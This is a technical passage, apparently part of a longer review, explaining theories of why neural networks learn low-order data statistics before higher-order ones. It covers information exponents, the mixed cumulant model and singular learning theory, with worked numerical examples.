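where σ′ is the slope of σ. To find out which statistics this average contains, they replaced σ with its power series. For example, the S-shaped function tanh(s) has a series that begins s − s³/3, which turns the average into

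E[y xᵢ] − E[s xᵢ] − E[y s² xᵢ] + (4/3) E[s³ xᵢ] + …

Since s is a weighted sum of coordinates, each factor of s adds one more coordinate and one more weight. The four terms shown therefore contain moments of orders one to four. If the weights are small enough to make s small, the later terms are smaller than the earlier ones.

The term E[y xᵢ] is half the difference between the class means. If it were the only term, the weight vector would keep growing in the direction

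m = (mean of class +1) − (mean of class −1)

A perceptron with these weights classifies an input by which class mean it is closer to.

The term E[s xᵢ] opposes this growth, and the weights settle where the two cancel. It contains the second moments of the whole dataset, which seem useless for telling the classes apart. But when the overall mean is zero, the matrix of second moments splits into two parts:

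E[x xᵀ] = W + m mᵀ/4

Here W is the average covariance within a class. Multiplying m mᵀ by any weight vector gives a multiple of m, so the balance requires W w to be proportional to m. The solution is

w ∝ W⁻¹m

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical rule that gives less weight to directions in which each class varies a lot.

The next term contains third moments, which add nothing new in this experiment because the two classes fill rectangles of the same shape. A rectangle is symmetric about its centre, so its third cumulants are zero and its third moments follow from the mean and covariance. If the classes were skewed, this term could change the classifier.

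The fourth-order term does change it. Refinetti and colleagues separated the fourth moments into a part that the means and covariances imply and a part that contains the fourth cumulants within each class, K. Only the second part changes the direction of the weights. If the classes are only slightly non-Gaussian, the correction to Fisher's discriminant is proportional to

−W⁻¹K(w, w, w)

where K(w, w, w) has the entries Σ Kᵢⱼₖₗ wⱼ wₖ wₗ, and w is Fisher's discriminant. The calculation gives the direction of the correction but not its size, because it treats the coefficients as fixed.

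For example, suppose the centres of two rectangles are 4 apart in each of two coordinates. Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 4. The rectangles are then about 3.5 wide in the first coordinate and 6.9 wide in the second. They overlap in the second coordinate but not in the first, so a classifier that uses only the first coordinate makes no mistakes.

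| Direction | Orders used | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | One | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher's linear discriminant | One and two | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fourth-cumulant correction | One, two and four | 1 | 0.06 |
| A perfect classifier | | 1 | 0 |

Adding some of the correction to Fisher's discriminant therefore moves it towards the perfect classifier. Refinetti and colleagues found the same for their rectangles. When they used the raw fourth moments instead of the cumulants, the correction pointed roughly opposite to Fisher's discriminant.

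The perceptron followed this sequence, and by about step 8,000 it had moved close to Fisher's discriminant. The series doesn't fully explain why, because the perceptron's initial weights had variance 1. That makes s typically about 1 in size, so the later terms were not necessarily small.

Deep networks are a bigger problem because the expansion is accurate only near the starting weights. A change in the first layer alters the features every later layer receives, and a network that learns features soon moves too far from those weights for a few terms to describe it. Refinetti and colleagues note that the analysis does not extend easily even to two layers. Image classifiers therefore need a different explanation.

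### Expanding the loss in moments

Belrose and colleagues expand the loss in the inputs instead of the weights, which allows them to consider any architecture. For a single input x with mean μ, the average loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (L″(μ)/2!) E[(x − μ)²] + (L‴(μ)/3!) E[(x − μ)³] + …

The first-order term is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero, so the mean matters only as the point where one evaluates the loss and its derivatives. With many coordinates, every combination of coordinates has a similar term.

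This formula is exact if the data have finite moments and the loss equals its Taylor series over the range of the data. ReLU networks fail the second condition because ReLU has no Taylor series at its corner. Belrose and colleagues point out that smooth functions can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes. However, for a standard smooth version of ReLU, the closer the approximation, the shorter the range over which its Taylor series around the bend converges.

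The factorials in the Taylor expansion reliably make high-order terms small only when the derivatives of the loss stay moderate. Suppose x is +½ or −½ with equal probability and the loss is exp(x). The second-order term is 0.125 and the fourth-order term is about 0.0026, which is 48 times smaller. But if the loss is exp(7x), as it might be after a weight has grown, the second-order term is 6.1 and the fourth-order term is slightly larger, at 6.3.

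Belrose and colleagues present the rest of the argument as intuition. They assume that the derivatives are well behaved at initialisation. They also expect moments to shrink with order about as fast as the number of moments grows, so the factorials make the higher-order terms small. During training, the derivatives become correlated with the corresponding moments, which can make the higher-order terms larger. They suppose that the second-order term becomes important first, then the third-order term, and so on. They also suggest that gradient descent works first on the terms that account for most of the loss.

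The assumption about the number of moments is doubtful for images. In the full formula, the factorials are larger than 1 only when a coordinate is repeated, so a term with three different pixels has the same coefficient, 1, as a term with two. CIFAR-10 has about 1,000 times as many third-order statistics as covariances. If the terms did not cancel, the average third-order term would have to be about 1,000 times smaller than the average covariance term for the totals to be equal. Belrose and colleagues expect moments to shrink this quickly when coordinates are independent, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

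A statistic could account for much of the loss and still be hard to exploit, because training follows the gradient, which depends on how that statistic's term changes with the weights. The expansion is therefore a reason to expect a bias toward low-order statistics, but not proof of one.

### The information exponent

A third line of work calculates the gradient directly for a neuron that has to find one hidden direction. Let v be that direction and w the neuron's weight vector, both of length 1. Their overlap is

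α = w·v

An overlap of 1 means the neuron's weight vector points along v, and an overlap of 0 means the two vectors are perpendicular. The squared entries of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so each entry is typically about 1/√d in size. The vector's component along v is typically about the same size, so the overlap starts near 1/√d, which is 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.01 for d = 10,000.

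Suppose the data are standard Gaussian in every direction except v. The neuron's weighted sum w·x then consists of α times the interesting quantity v·x, plus Gaussian noise. When independent variables are added, their cumulants add too, and multiplying a variable by α multiplies its k-th cumulant by αᵏ. Gaussian noise has no cumulants above order two, so for these orders

k-th cumulant of w·x = αᵏ × (k-th cumulant of v·x)

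If the data have extra variance along v, the extra variance in w·x is α² times as large. The weighted sum therefore weakens higher-order structure much more than low-order structure. At d = 100, a randomly initialised neuron receives about a hundredth of the extra variance, but only a ten-thousandth of the fourth cumulant.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, turned this kind of difference into a general classification. They expand the average loss in powers of α around α = 0. The order of the first non-zero term is the information exponent, k*. If the loss falls in proportion to α to the power k*, its slope is proportional to α to the power k* − 1, and the overlap initially grows as

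dα/dt = c α^(k*−1)

where c depends on the strength of the signal. With c = 1, one can solve this equation for the time until the overlap reaches 0.5:

| k* | Growth rate | Time for d = 100 | Time for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 2 | α | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | α² | 8 | 98 |
| 4 | α³ | 48 | 5,000 |

The learning time is log(0.5√d) for k* = 2 and (d − 4)/2 for k* = 4, where d is the dimension. Increasing d from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the learning time by about 2.4 when k* = 2 and by about 100 when k* = 4.

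The strength of a statistic still matters. If a covariance signal has strength c₂ and a fourth-order signal has strength c₄, the fourth-order signal initially has a larger effect on training when c₄α³ exceeds c₂α. With α = 1/√d, this requires c₄ to be more than d times c₂. Under this account, a very strong higher-order statistic can therefore be learned first, but the required strength grows with the dimension d. This is partly consistent with the suggestion in *Position* that networks favour unusually common patterns, since a more common pattern would normally give a stronger signal.

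For a neuron that learns a function f(v·x) from standard Gaussian inputs, k* is the lowest order, from 1 up, at which the average of f times the Hermite polynomial of that order is not zero. The Hermite polynomials of orders 1 to 4 are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. They separate the orders much as cumulants do. For example, if z has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of z⁴ − 6z² + 3 is E[z⁴] − 3, which is the fourth cumulant of z.

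The exponent can differ between functions that look alike. The function z³ has an information exponent of 1 because it is correlated with z, whereas z³ − 3z has an exponent of 3. Ben Arous and colleagues ran simulations in 3,000 dimensions, using 300,000 examples for z², which has an exponent of 2, and 90 million for z³ − 3z. Nearly all of this data went into reaching a noticeable overlap. When they started the neuron at an overlap of 0.5, it learned both functions quickly.

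The pretrained ResNet18 of Refinetti and colleagues showed the same order on CIFAR-10, only faster, which is hard to explain by gradient size alone. A network already trained on photographs should start with much larger overlaps on a new set of photographs, so it should be able to skip most of the search. Perhaps the ResNet18 still had to learn which of its existing features were relevant to the new classes, but theorems about a single randomly initialised neuron do not cover that process.

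### Why noise makes the gap wider

The table gives times for a neuron that follows the average gradient exactly. SGD uses individual examples, and the gradient from one example is mostly noise.

Suppose every step uses a fresh example and a learning rate of η. Each step then changes α by a systematic amount of about ηα^(k*−1) and a random amount of about η. Over n steps the random changes partly cancel, leaving a total of about η√n. If this total is much larger than the initial overlap of 1/√d, it drowns out the signal. The learning rate can therefore be at most about

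η = 1/√(dn)

The growth equation gives the total training time, ηn, that the neuron needs. For k* of three or more, this is about d^((k*−2)/2). Substituting the largest allowed learning rate gives

√(n/d) ≥ d^((k*−2)/2)

n ≥ d^(k*−1)

For k* = 4, the neuron needs about d³ examples and a learning rate of about 1/d². For k* = 2, the same reasoning gives about d log² d examples.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these estimates are correct up to logarithmic factors. For k* of three or more, SGD finds the direction given well over d^(k*−1) log² d examples and suitable step sizes, and it fails with far fewer than d^(k*−1) examples. The theorem assumes a positive initial overlap. If k* is odd and the overlap starts negative, the gradient pushes it towards zero.

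The theorem also fixes the length of the weight vector at 1, which ordinary training does not do. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) removes this restriction. It covers targets that depend on only a few directions in the input, and a broad class of networks, including deep ones, that begin by multiplying the input by a weight matrix. As long as rare, extreme gradients do not dominate, standard SGD still needs at least about d^(k*−1) examples when k* is two or more. Before that point, noise moves the weights almost like a random walk, which in d dimensions keeps an overlap of only about 1/√d with any given direction. So for these targets, a high information exponent increases the number of examples SGD needs across this broader class of networks, even when the length of the weights can change.

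The size of the early training signal depends on how training uses the data. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, studied what happens when SGD takes two steps in a row on the same example. The first step changes the neuron's output by an amount that depends on the label y, so the gradient at the second step contains y² and higher powers as well as y. These higher powers can expose a lower-order signal. For example, the function z³ − 3z has an information exponent of 3, but its square has an exponent of 2.

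The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. Tsiolis and colleagues proved that reusing examples lets SGD reach the sample complexity set by the generative exponent, but only if the learning rate for the first step is large enough. With a small learning rate, the term containing y² is too weak and the original information exponent still applies. Ordinary training reuses data many times, so a high information exponent need not mean slow learning.

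This shortcut helps less with two classes, because if the labels are +1 and −1, y² is always 1 and contains no information. Tsiolis and colleagues report that another method, smoothing the loss by averaging it over nearby weights, can reduce the requirement to about d^(k*/2) examples. For a fourth-order statistic that is d², which matches the limit Székely and colleagues found for a wide class of efficient algorithms. Even with the best of these methods, separating two classes by their fourth cumulants takes far more data than separating them by their covariances.

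### The mixed cumulant model

To study low and high orders in the same dataset, Bardone and Goldt devised the mixed cumulant model. Bardone and colleagues later used a version of it to analyse image generators. Each input in this version is

x = √β₂ g u + √β₄ b v + z

The vectors u and v are hidden directions at right angles to each other. The variable g is standard Gaussian, b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and z is Gaussian noise. Both g and b are latent variables, meaning the network never receives them directly. The constants β₂ and β₄ set the strength of the two signals.

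Along u, the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 + β₂, so the covariance is enough to identify u. Along v, the noise variance is reduced to 1 − β₄, which makes the total variance 1. If g and b are independent, the mean and covariance don't distinguish v from an ordinary direction. The lowest-order statistic that does is the fourth cumulant, which is −2β₄². When β₄ = 1, the inputs along v are +1 or −1 with equal probability.

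Bardone and colleagues compare u to a broad, low-frequency pattern in an image and v to a small edge detector. They analysed the simplest denoiser that can learn v, a single neuron with a direct connection from input to output:

S(x) = −x − σ(w·x) w

Their version of the information exponent is the lowest order at which the data differ from a standard Gaussian and the neuron can make use of the difference. It therefore depends on the activation function σ as well as the data. With suitable activation functions, it is 2 for the covariance direction and 4 for the cumulant direction, which leads to these sample complexities:

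| Direction | Latent variables | Examples needed | For d = 1,024, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (covariance) | Either | About d log² d | 49,000 |
| v (fourth cumulant) | Independent | At least d³ | 1.1 billion |
| v (fourth cumulant) | Positively correlated | About d log² d | 49,000 |

When the latent variables are independent, the theorem proves the distributional simplicity bias for this model, but the predicted gap is too large for photographs. A greyscale CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and the U-Net that Bardone and colleagues trained on such images began to use higher-order statistics after about 100,000 of them, rather than the predicted billion. They acknowledge that even d² examples, or about a million here, would be too many to explain such a quick change. The U-Net is much larger than the simple denoiser and was trained with a different optimiser, but such a large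 discrepancy suggests that the model with independent latent variables leaves out something important about images.

### How correlated latent variables help

Bardone and Goldt answer that the low-order and higher-order structure in real data have related causes. They model this by setting b to the sign of g, so an input with a positive component along u tends to have a positive component along v as well.

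They showed the effect for a single neuron that distinguishes mixed cumulant inputs from standard Gaussian ones. While the overlaps αᵤ and αᵥ with the two directions are small, they change approximately as

dαᵤ/dt = 2c₂ αᵤ + c₁₁ αᵥ

dαᵥ/dt = c₁₁ αᵤ + 4c₄ αᵥ³ − 2c₂ αᵤ² αᵥ

The coefficient c₁₁ is positive only if the latent variables are positively correlated. If they are independent, it is zero, and only the tiny cubic term moves the neuron towards v. The last term even pulls αᵥ back towards zero, because when a weight vector of fixed length turns towards u, its components in other directions shrink.

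Suppose d = 10,000 and the overlaps αᵤ and αᵥ both start at 0.01. With a coefficient of 1, the cubic pull towards v is 0.000001. If the latent variables are correlated with c₁₁ = 0.5, they add a pull of 0.005, which is 5,000 times as large. This additional pull grows as the neuron learns u. If αᵤ grows at a rate equal to its own value and we ignore the smaller terms, αᵤ reaches 0.5 at time 3.9, when αᵥ is about 0.26. With the cubic term alone, αᵥ would take until about time 5,000 to reach 0.5.

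A single neuron benefits from the correlation only if its two initial overlaps have the same sign, which happens in half of random starts. Otherwise, the correlation pushes both overlaps towards zero. Bardone and Goldt saw no such failures in wide two-layer networks, where some neurons are bound to start with overlaps of the same sign.

The size of the speed-up also depends on the learning rate. The near-linear result uses fairly large steps, but with steps that large, noise keeps the theory from describing the independent case for long enough to compare the two. With steps small enough for a direct comparison, learning v takes about d² log² d examples when the latent variables are correlated and at least d³ when they are independent. This speed-up is smaller, but still large in high dimensions.

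One could object that the correlation simply turns v into a low-order statistic. It does put v into the covariance matrix, which gains a term proportional to

E[g b] (u vᵀ + v uᵀ)

Bardone and Goldt tested this objection by evaluating their two-layer networks on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Performance on the two datasets separated after about 10,000 steps, so the networks had not learned v from the covariance alone. When the latent variables were independent, the separation took more than a million steps. The covariance seems to move some neurons towards v early in training, after which they can use the higher-order statistics directly. Tilting u and v towards each other without correlating the latent variables did not speed up learning.

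When a network learns a function of Gaussian inputs, learning a low-order term can also help it learn a higher-order one. Bardone and Goldt used a target with a second-order term in direction u and a fourth-order term in direction v. Adding the product (u·x)(v·x) to the target made the network learn v sooner, because once a neuron has learned u, the product gives a first-order signal for v. Other researchers call this pattern a staircase, because each direction a network learns makes the next one easier to learn.

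In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) consider data in which no second-order statistic reveals the hidden direction. They find that an autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input) with one hidden neuron and a suitable activation function can still recover the direction through higher-order dependence, provided the information exponent is finite. So a network can find both low-order and higher-order structure even when the covariance doesn't link them.

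Correlated latent variables would explain why networks trained on photographs use low-order statistics first but begin to use higher-order ones soon afterwards. When Bardone and Goldt correlated the latent variables, the plateaus disappeared and the loss curve resembled the smooth curve of the same network on CIFAR-10. This evidence is indirect, because a similar loss curve doesn't show that photographs contain such correlations.

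### Keeping the weights on a sphere

Bardone and colleagues' theorems for the denoiser use a modified form of SGD that rescales the weight vector to length 1 after each step. Here the rescaling can determine whether the neuron learns anything, although theorists often treat it as a technical convenience.

Without rescaling, the average update also has a component along w, which changes the length of w. For many activation functions this component is negative, so it shrinks the weights. The pull towards v is proportional to α³ and is initially far too weak to counteract this shrinkage. Bardone and colleagues proved that under these conditions both the length of the weight vector and its overlap with v shrink almost to zero, however long training continues.

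When w = 0, the denoiser is S(x) = −x. If v is the only hidden direction, this is the right denoiser for Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. The neuron therefore stops at the best solution that uses only low-order statistics, even when σ has the ideal shape for representing the true distribution. But small changes to the activation function can reverse this outcome. For example, replacing −tanh(z) with −tanh(10z)/10 makes the extra part positive, so it no longer pulls the weights to zero.

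Larger networks can avoid the problem without such changes. Bardone and colleagues trained two-layer autoencoders in 100 dimensions without constraining the length of the weights. A network with a single hidden neuron failed to find v, but one with 100 hidden neurons succeeded using ReLU, even though the theory for one neuron predicts that ReLU will fail. The larger network succeeded with both ordinary SGD and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They suggest that neurons in a wide network may push one another apart and so counteract the pull towards zero.

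## The loss–complexity tradeoff as an explanation

The size of a gradient determines which way a network moves first. A second explanation, the loss–complexity tradeoff, compares the solutions the network could move towards. A solution that uses only low-order statistics is simpler than one that also uses higher-order statistics, but it usually predicts less accurately. With little data, the simpler solution can be the better choice. As the amount of data grows, accuracy matters more, and complex solutions replace simpler ones. The mathematics of this tradeoff comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings compute the same function.

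### Posterior weight and free energy

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible weight settings w instead of choosing one. The distribution starts as a prior φ(w), which represents how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. After n examples, the learner multiplies each setting's prior by the probability of those examples under that setting, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

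If the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, as it is for language models, the multiplier is exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n(w) is the average loss on the n examples. The total weight of a region U of the parameter space, before rescaling, is then

Z_n(U) = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over all w in U

and the region's free energy is

F_n(U) = −log Z_n(U)

A lower free energy means a higher posterior probability. All logarithms here are natural, so a region whose free energy is lower by 10 is about 22,000 times as probable. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) states that the region with the lowest free energy largely determines the free energy of the whole parameter space.

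Suppose one region takes up a tenth of the prior and has a loss of 1.0 throughout, while another takes up a millionth of the prior and has a loss of 0.9. Their free energies are

n + 2.3 and 0.9n + 13.8

The larger, less accurate region has the lower free energy until n reaches about 115, after which the more accurate one does. The calculation contains no explicit penalty for complexity. The larger region has the lower free energy at first only because it contains more parameter settings.

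### The local learning coefficient

In a real network the loss varies within a region. As examples accumulate, they rule out settings that are only slightly worse than the best one, so the part of the region that still matters keeps shrinking. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how fast it shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings near a local minimum whose loss is within ε of that minimum. For small ε,

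V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When m is 1, the logarithmic factor disappears. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. If λ is 4.5, for instance, halving ε divides the volume by about 23, which is 2 to the power 4.5.

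Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, works out two simple cases. The first has one weight, w, and a loss that exceeds its minimum by w². This excess is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. The same reasoning gives λ = d/2 whenever the loss curves upward in all d directions, with each weight contributing ½.

The other case has two weights and an excess loss of a²b². This happens if a neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b produces the output abx when the right output is zero. Either weight can take any value as long as the other is zero, so the best settings form two crossing lines. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the settings with an excess below ε cover an area of

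4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

so λ is ½ and m is 2. There are two weights, but λ is the same as for one. When ε is 0.0001, these settings cover 5.6% of the square, whereas an excess loss of a² + b² would leave only 0.008%. Networks have a great deal of this kind of redundancy, which is why the number of weights is a poor guide to a solution's complexity.

### Watanabe's formula and its conditions

With n examples, a learner can hardly distinguish settings whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n, because their total losses then differ by less than 1. When m is 1, the settings that close to the minimum have a volume of roughly n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this volume is λ log n. Adding the loss at the minimum itself gives Watanabe's formula:

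F_n ≈ nL + λ log n

The full version also has a term −(m−1) log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The theorem Levine states requires independent examples, a smooth prior that is positive everywhere, and a limit on how much certain log-probability ratios vary between examples. The loss must also equal its Taylor series around every point, which strictly speaking rules out ReLU networks. The model must be able to represent the true distribution exactly.

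That last condition is a problem here, because a solution that ignores higher-order statistics does not represent the true distribution. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a local version of the formula, which applies around any local minimum of the expected loss, given some technical conditions. Even this weaker requirement may not hold, because a network that has learned only bigrams could be at a saddle, a point where the gradient vanishes but some directions still lead downhill. At a saddle, V(ε) does not shrink to zero, and Levine lists finding the right replacement for λ as an open problem, even for linear networks.

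### When a more complex solution takes over

Suppose a simple solution has loss L₁ and complexity λ₁, and a more complex one has a lower loss L₂ and a higher complexity λ₂. Let ΔL = L₁ − L₂ be the loss saved and Δλ = λ₂ − λ₁ the complexity added. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

F₁ − F₂ ≈ nΔL − Δλ log n

The complex solution has the lower free energy once this is positive, so the switch comes when

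n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives the same condition. Its left side increases without limit once n is above 3, so with enough data the more accurate solution is always eventually favored, however complex it is.

The right side is the complexity added per unit of reduction in loss, and this ratio, not complexity alone, determines the order. Suppose one improvement adds 10 to λ and reduces the loss by 0.01, while an unrelated one adds 100 and reduces the loss by 1. The ratios are 1,000 and 100, so the more complex improvement appears first, at about 650 examples, and the simpler one appears at about 9,100.

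Carroll and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the more accurate solution is also less complex, the formula never favours the less accurate one, and learning should go straight to the accurate solution. If the more accurate solution is more complex and clearly more accurate, learning should pass through the simple solution first. If it is much more complex and only slightly more accurate, the switch needs so much data that training may end before it happens.

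Complexity can also fall. When two solutions have the same loss, the terms the short formula omits can favour the more complex one at first, and the learner later moves to the simpler one. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* calls this a Type-B transition.

### Token tables with ten tokens

Suppose a language has ten tokens, and a learner predicts the last token of independent three-token texts. A unigram table ignores the first two tokens and stores ten probabilities, of which only 9 are free because they add up to 1. A bigram table stores a separate list of probabilities for each possible second token, which makes 90 free parameters. A trigram table stores a list for each possible pair of preceding tokens, which makes 900. If every probability is positive, the loss curves upward in all directions and λ is half the number of free parameters, which gives 4.5, 45 and 450.

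Suppose the bigram table lowers the loss by 0.2 nats compared with the unigram table, and the trigram table lowers it by another 0.05. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, equal to about 1.44 bits.) For the switch from unigrams to bigrams,

Δλ / ΔL = 40.5 / 0.2 = 202.5

which gives n ≈ 1,480. For the switch from bigrams to trigrams,

Δλ / ΔL = 405 / 0.05 = 8,100

which gives n ≈ 92,600. The free energies, leaving out the part of the loss that all three tables share, are as follows:

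| Examples | Unigram table | Bigram table | Trigram table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **281** | 361 | 3,108 |
| 10,000 | 2,541 | **914** | 4,145 |
| 100,000 | 25,052 | 5,518 | **5,181** |

The switches are abrupt. Near 1,480 examples, each additional example changes the difference in free energy by about 0.17. Ignoring chance variation in the data, the odds therefore go from 100 to 1 in favour of the unigram table to 100 to 1 against it within about 50 examples.

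The order of the switches is more reliable than the precise numbers. For models like these tables, the exact expansion has log(n/2π) instead of log n, plus terms for the prior and the curvature of the loss. Including the 2π alone would move the switches to about 1,030 and 76,000. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to computer programs, warns that terms of all these sizes can compete. The terms left out of the short formula matter most when n is small, and the distributional simplicity bias is mainly a claim about early learning.

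If the bigram table instead reduced the loss by only 0.01 nats and the trigram table reduced it by another 0.24, the total reduction would be the same as before. The trigram table would overtake the unigram table at about 17,400 examples, while the bigram table would need about 43,200 to do so. The bigram table would therefore never have the lowest free energy, and the learner would go directly from unigrams to trigrams.

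With three solutions like these, training has a stage at the middle one only if the step up to it adds less complexity per unit of loss reduction than the next step does. Those ratios were 202.5 and 8,100 in the original example, and 4,050 and about 1,690 in the altered one. If the middle solution doesn't reduce the loss, as with pairs of coordinates in the parity task, there is no such stage. This fits the results of Edelman and colleagues, whose transformers skipped the long unigram plateau when unigram counts contained no information.

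The example is simplified in that it compares three separate tables, whereas a network would need regions of a single parameter space that act like each of them.

### From the formula to the bias

To turn the formula into an explanation of why networks learn low-order statistics first, one has to add three premises:

1. A learning network moves between solutions in the order in which they come to have the lowest free energy.
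2. Solutions based on low-order statistics add less complexity per unit of loss saved than solutions based on higher-order ones.
3. Training time plays the part of the number of examples, n.

Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learners, so it doesn't link SGD to free energy or training time to the amount of data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues combine both links in the hypothesis that SGD at step t favours the solutions that the posterior would favour for some number of samples n that grows with t. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) builds a similar assumption into a model of how transformers change strategy during training. Carroll and colleagues say that the principle behind any such correspondence is still unknown. Researchers have looked for signs of the correspondence by estimating the LLC as networks train.

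The premise about low-order statistics concerns only the data and the solutions a network can represent, so we can examine it without settling those questions.

### Whether low-order statistics are cheaper

The token tables seem to support the premise. Each additional order multiplies the number of parameters by the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a bigram table has about 2.5 billion free parameters and a trigram table about 125 trillion. To be learned first, trigrams would have to reduce the loss by roughly 50,000 times as much as bigrams do.

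But networks don't store tables. The subnetworks that Chang and Bergen extracted from Pythia approximated bigram predictions for a vocabulary of about that size with roughly 10 million weights, not counting embeddings. Some higher-order rules are also compact. Suppose the tokens are digits and each one is the last digit of the sum of the two before it. A trigram table needs 900 free parameters to record this rule, whereas a network that can add needs far fewer. A statistic's complexity depends on what the network can represent easily, and its order is only a rough guide.

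The network's size may matter too. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* fitted its model to transformers of different widths, and the estimated penalty for complexity fell as the feedforward layers widened. If this holds generally, larger networks should move on to higher-order statistics sooner. Larger Pythia models did enter the n-gram phases earlier, but the image classifiers that Belrose and colleagues trained showed almost no effect of size.

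The loss saved is easier to study than the complexity added. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) look for the natural units of pattern in text. They start from the table of probabilities q(y|x) that a continuation y follows a context x, where x and y can each be several tokens long. They then use singular value decomposition to split this table into a sum of simpler ones, which they call modes. Each mode pairs a group of contexts with a group of continuations, and its singular value gives its size.

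The simplest mode is what they call an absolute bigram, in which y always follows x and never follows anything else. When the decomposition weights contexts by how often they occur, the size of this mode is

√q(x)

which is the square root of the pattern's probability. The formula is the same whether x is one token or several. A pair of tokens that makes up one text position in 10,000 has a mode of size 0.01, while a three-token phrase that makes up one in 100 has a mode of size 0.1.

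The loss saved also depends on frequency. If a model used to give y a probability of p₀ after x and now gives it a probability of 1, its average loss falls by

q(x) log(1/p₀)

With p₀ = 1/50,000, learning the rare pair saves about 0.001 nats, and learning the common three-token phrase saves about 0.11 nats. If both add similar amounts of complexity, the tradeoff predicts that networks will learn the phrase first. This is close to the suggestion in *Position* that networks favour unusually common patterns.

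In text, low-order patterns tend to be more common than higher-order ones. A three-token sequence can never be more frequent than either of the pairs inside it, and a single pair can be part of many longer sequences. Chen and Murfet observe that many modes with long contexts or continuations look like descendants of shorter ones. So learning a low-order pattern should usually reduce the loss more than learning a longer pattern that contains it. The digit-sum example is an exception if the first two digits are random, because all pairs of digits are then equally common and learning them does not reduce the loss.

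The modes that Chen and Murfet found in Pythia's training text, the Pile, are recognisable patterns of English. The largest mode for single-token contexts includes "Additionally" and "Similarly", which are usually followed by a comma. For two-token contexts, one mode groups "in response", "in order" and "were subjected", all followed by "to", and another groups contexts followed by a closing bracket. The sizes of these modes can't be used to tell which patterns reduce the loss most, because the researchers gave every context equal weight in this part of the study. A mode's size therefore mostly reflects how many different contexts share a continuation, not how often those contexts occur.

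Chen and Murfet's main theorem is that small modes barely affect estimates of the LLC. It assumes that the network's gradient hardly responds to those modes, and they defend this assumption partly by supposing that networks learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. Using the theorem to explain the order of learning would therefore be circular. They also don't estimate how much complexity each mode adds, so their results bear on only one of the two quantities in the crossover condition's ratio. It is plausible that low-order statistics of text add less complexity for each unit of loss they remove, mainly because they are so frequent, but nobody has established this by measuring both quantities.

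### Description length and coloured digits

The tradeoff also has a version in terms of data compression. Minus the logarithm of the probability a learner assigns to some data is the length of the code needed to send the data to someone with the same learner. A free energy is therefore already a code length. Marty and colleagues use a simpler code with two parts, in which the sender first describes a model and then uses it to encode the labels:

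total length = bits to describe the model + N × bits per label

Here N is the number of training examples. A more complex model gives the shorter total once

N > extra bits to describe it / bits saved per label

This is the same kind of crossover, except that the cost of the model stays fixed and does not grow with log n.

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on a version of Colored MNIST, in which a network must classify handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. They coloured each digit red or green according to its label, and reversed the colour code between two groups of images, called environments.

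In one scenario, 75% of the images came from the first environment, so colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. The best predictor using only colour needs 0.81 bits to encode each label, while the shape of the digit determines the label completely. If describing the shapes took 810 more bits than describing the colour rule, the shape predictor should give the shorter total description after about 1,000 examples.

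In the other scenario, the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. A column of pixels at the edge of each image held a watermark, one of 50 random patterns belonging to that image's environment. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and combine it with the colour to predict every label correctly. The theory predicts that networks rely on shape at moderate N and on the watermarks at larger N.

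Marty and colleagues estimated how many bits each solution takes to describe by shuffling every feature except one and training fresh networks on increasing amounts of the shuffled data. They then added up how much worse each network's predictions were than the final network's. If the loss stayed 0.5 bits above its final value for the first 1,000 examples and then dropped to it, the estimate would be 500 bits. A solution is simple by this measure if a network learns it from few examples.

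They compared the predicted switching points with those of actual networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. To find out which feature a network relied on, they shuffled the features one at a time in the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. Across different noise levels and numbers of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch from one feature to another.

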